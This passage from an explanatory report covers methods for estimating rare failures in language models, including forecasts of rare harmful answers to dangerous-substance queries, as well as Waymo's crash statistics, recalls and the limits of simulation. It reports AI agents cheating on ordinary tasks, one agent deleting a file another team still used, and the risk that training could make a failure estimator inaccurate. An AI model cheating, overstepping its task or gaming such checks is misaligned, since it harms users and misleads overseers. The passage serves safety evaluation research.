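The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, but an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were adjusted before scoring, using tokens whose true probabilities were known. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester who knew those probabilities wouldn't need the estimates.

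A repeat of the comparison left out the adjustment and used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. Activations vary continuously, so they are easier to change by small amounts. With similar penalties for underestimates and overestimates, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With much larger penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. The new method replaces real activations with an approximate distribution, and when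 that distribution had the wrong tail, its estimates were sometimes far too low.

These experiments concern single tokens and tiny models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to severe behaviour, including in commercial models that testers can only query. Its estimates agreed closely with those from plain sampling where both were available, and it claims accuracy only in that range.

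### When nobody can find the input

Wu and Hilton expect activation extrapolation to have an advantage when failing inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example involves a *hash function*, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard hash function, produce a chosen string.

A model might misbehave only when the hash of its input equals one particular string. Importance sampling needs examples of failure, and no search will find one. But someone who understood that the model was computing a hash could treat each of the 2^256 possible strings as equally likely, and estimate the probability of failure at 1 in 2^256 without seeing one. Fitting bell curves to activations wouldn't be enough, because the estimate depends on knowing that the model computes a hash.

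Adversarial training needs inputs that make the model fail, such as the passages that Redwood Research's contractors wrote. Wu and Hilton propose a more general method, which trains a model to minimise an estimate of its failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to a form of adversarial training, because the sampling finds failing inputs and the model trains on them. With a different kind of estimate, training could make a failure less likely even if nobody had found an input that caused it.

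Training could also lower the estimate without making the model safer, by changing the model in ways that make the estimator inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore calls for an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower its estimates.

### Reading the probability from the network

After the 2024 study, Hilton and colleagues turned from language models to theory. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same computing time. Its example is a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10^18 random samples to observe one catastrophe. A tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate their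 probabilities separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. As with Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel design, the multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple, untrained networks with random weights. Their method first describes the inputs by their averages, their correlations, and corrections for how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes this description, without running the network on any inputs.

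One test measured how well the method estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs, its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. Plain sampling with the same budget would give an estimate of zero 99% of the time. The method remained better than the alternatives until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one over the number of sampled runs.

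The estimate changes smoothly with the network's weights, so it can also be used to train the network. Wu and colleagues suggest, but haven't demonstrated, that such training could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in its training runs. In their training experiment, a very small network learned to copy another, and training on the estimate was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

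Trained networks are the main obstacle. Training creates specific patterns among the activations that the current method would ignore. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes handling these patterns as essential for practical use, and the center's researchers hope to record them as they form during training. The researchers also need a way to describe real users' queries, which don't follow a known formula. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who rejoined the center as executive director in 2026, gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

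### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to predict how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the r(x) defined earlier, which shows how likely the model is to give a harmful answer even if the query has never produced one. They then use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the highest values to the larger set.

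Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the worst 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^(−6) and the worst 0.1% have ones above 10^(−4). Each tenfold increase in n then reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. In 100,000 queries, the worst should have an elicitation probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, although the highest figure measured in the test might be only about 1 in 10,000.

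The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their *base models*, the versions before safety training. The queries asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst score among 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

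Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities for whole answers, and they report accurate forecasts from their reworded requests. But they used about 2,300 queries to forecast the worst of about 5,400, a very short extrapolation. They also split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

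Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. A new jailbreak violates that assumption. A phrase that triggers harmful answers but appears in none of the test queries might violate it too, because the ten highest values would then come from a different failure mode than the one the phrase triggers.

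### Failures that are still common

Many failures of current models are frequent enough to measure by counting. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

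Gemini 3.8 Flash can be tested without importance sampling, because measuring a rate of 62.8% to within 10% of its value takes about 60 independent runs. Measuring a rate of 0.8% as accurately takes about 12,000. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, the 0.8% would be one case of cheating in 125 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

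## What driverless cars on public roads have shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is enough to measure how often they are in crashes that injure someone, but not how often they are in fatal crashes.

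### Crashes by severity

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and classes each one by the worst injury to anyone involved. Waymo announced the latest results in September 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
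|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals here treat the human rate as exactly known.

Waymo's crash rate is less certain for more severe crashes. The highest plausible rate is 1.3 times the lowest for injury crashes and 14 times the lowest for serious crashes. The reduction in serious crashes is still clear, because even at the highest plausible rate Waymo would have about 9 of them, compared with 58 for human drivers.

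Dividing the data by city weakens the evidence further. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10, or in Atlanta, where they would have had about 2. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have no serious crashes about 1 time in 20,000 in Los Angeles, but about 15% of the time in Atlanta.

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over that distance at the current benchmark rate, so 85% fewer means about two. Two crashes are compatible with a reduction from 40% to 98%. The later miles mattered mainly because they raised the low end of that range to 85%.

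The count of three could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks the severity as unknown when it can't obtain one. At least four crashes since June may also qualify. In July, a car in Los Angeles seriously injured a pedestrian and then hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The Machine Record also describes a speeding SUV that hit a Waymo in the same city in September. Its entries for Atlanta and Phoenix describe similar crashes in October and November, the second of which left a person with life-threatening injuries. If all four count, Waymo has had seven serious crashes in roughly 350 million miles, compared with about 75 expected for human drivers, which is still a reduction of about 90%.

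### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, allow a rough comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's cities. That is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, or about 6 over the distance Waymo has driven.

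At least two fatal crashes involved driverless Waymos in that period. One, in San Francisco in January 2025, involved a car with nobody in it, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The other was in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind, and that another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025).

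Two fatal crashes instead of the six expected at the human rate would be a 67% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it. A fleet with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The human benchmark is also uncertain, because it covers whole urban areas and Waymo drives more in some parts of them than in others.

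With no further fatal crashes, Waymo would have needed about 330 million miles in total for the whole interval to fall below the human rate. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, that would have taken another 14 weeks. But in August a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's analysis. Counting this death would raise the required distance to about 400 million miles.

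These figures cover involvement in fatal crashes, regardless of who was responsible. If Waymo's software was not responsible for any death in the 271 million miles, the rule of three puts its rate of such deaths below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Comparing that with human drivers would require a human rate that also counted only deaths for which the driver was responsible.

### An independent count

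Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo's crashes separately, using reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These include incidents no human driver would report to the police, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they reached agreement.

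From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

The result depends heavily on which incidents count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents before this screening, and including all of them would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human one. The researchers excluded 308 of them. For Waymo's rate to equal the human rate, 139 of those exclusions would have to be wrong. That would be a large error, particularly since the researchers counted doubtful cases as crashes.

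Cities differed widely, as the following intervals, calculated from the study's counts, show:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

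The Austin figure is almost uninformative because the cars had driven only 555,000 miles there. The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be largely due to the choice of benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts its benchmark to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which gives human rates of 6.71 and 1.95. With these benchmarks, Waymo finds a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

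In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but the analyses don't establish where the advantage is greatest. The results also don't apply to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Objections to the comparison

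The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below this benchmark doesn't make a car "safe", because the benchmark reflects how people drive on average, not how well they could drive. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety today. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is difficult to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

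Because Waymo's cars are also newer than most, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared their insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than cars in general, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference.

Many of Waymo's cars are empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as its reduction in injury crashes.

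Analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has too few miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers, but it can't be used to predict crash rates on freeways or icy roads.

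Crash counts also miss some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report.

The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting them by version would leave too little data on each. The total therefore describes the fleet's past performance and can't rule out a new fault in the latest update.

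### Passing stopped school buses

Such a fault appeared in autumn 2025, when some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, for school buses and then drove on too early. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the signals end. Waymo described the cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

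Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October after noticing that these incidents had become more frequent. They installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, and in December the company formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

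The fault caused few illegal passes per mile driven. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that the fleet drove more than 100 million miles between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, which suggests it drove about 30 million in the nine weeks when most cars had the fault. Twelve citations over that distance would be one per 2.5 million miles, slightly more frequent than crashes that set off an airbag. The true rate of illegal passes was higher, since the first known incident brought no citation. Waymo didn't report how many stopped school buses its cars met, so the chance of failure at each one is unknown and could have been high despite the low rate per mile.

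The situation was foreseeable, because school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day and Waymo had programmed its cars to respond to them. Simulation could probably have exposed the fault, but this is an inference, since the recall report doesn't describe the tests before the August release. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it. The simulated bus would have had to stay stopped long enough for the car to start moving again, perhaps with other vehicles waiting nearby.

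The incidents continued after the correction, but not necessarily for the same reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one that happened on 12 January 2026 in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

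Here the car detected that it needed help, as Plaut and colleagues' agent is designed to do, but the person who responded gave it a wrong answer. The school district reported another incident two days later. The board had not yet determined the cause of either incident, so the evidence doesn't show whether the November correction failed.

### Driving into flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars might do the same on any higher-speed road, and that entering deep water can cause a loss of control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

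On the day of the incident, Waymo first used weather rules and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The restriction makes the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road, but no less likely to drive into one if they do. It works much like a shield whose rules engineers write in advance. It can take effect within hours, but it protects passengers only from floods that can be predicted from the forecasts and maps.

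The hazard appears to have been much rarer than a stopped school bus. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and its chronology lists only the April incident, although the fleet had already driven over 220 million miles. But cars may have driven through floods earlier without anyone recording it.

Flooding was plainly foreseeable, since the car could detect it. The fault was in how the car responded. Engineers could have simulated a flooded lane at 40 miles per hour and seen the car slow down without stopping. But to treat that as a failure, they would have needed either a rule that the car must stop for water of uncertain depth or a simulation of what deep water does to a car. Waymo didn't say whether it had run such a test.

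Neither fault added to the crash counts in the recall reports, so a fleet with either fault could still have an excellent safety record.

### Does a simulated failure rate predict the road?

Waymo has tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the crash records can't show how the remaining human driver would have responded to a car that behaved differently, so researchers have to assume a response.

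The same difficulty affects any simulated estimate of the failure probability p. An error in the assumed frequency of a dangerous situation carries over directly to the estimate. Suppose a driver speeds through a red light into the car's path once every 10 million miles, and one in five of these events causes a serious injury. That produces 2 serious crashes per 100 million miles. If a traffic model is trained on a million recorded miles, there is a 90% chance that those miles include no such driver. If the model makes these drivers ten times too rare, the simulated rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles, however many runs the testers perform. Importance sampling reduces the noise in the estimate but can't correct this error.

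The serious crashes reported since June suggest that these situations matter most. In each crash, another vehicle hit the Waymo, and in three, that vehicle was travelling fast. Understanding AI likewise found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of the 78 injury and airbag crashes it reviewed.

Published checks of learned traffic models provide little independent evidence that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Liu and colleagues' simulated drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan, but the researchers had used Michigan's crash records to build the simulation. Feng and colleagues checked their accelerated estimate against ordinary tests in the same simulated traffic, which supports their sampling method but doesn't show whether real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

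A simulator can also match the total crash rate closely while making large errors in the rare cases. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions and only 15 were collisions between vehicles at intersections. A simulator that predicted only 5 of those 15, but got every other count right, would have a total only about 5% too low, yet it would badly underestimate the danger at intersections. The school bus incident shows that a simulator would also have to include the remote assistant's errors.

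Road data can test such predictions, but only for common crashes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to check a simulated rate to within about 15%. Only three serious crashes occurred over the same distance, a count compatible with a simulator that predicted one or a simulator that predicted eight. Measuring the serious crash rate to within 20% would require about 100 serious crashes, which would take more than 40 years at the present rate and 4 million miles a week. The software would change many times during that period.
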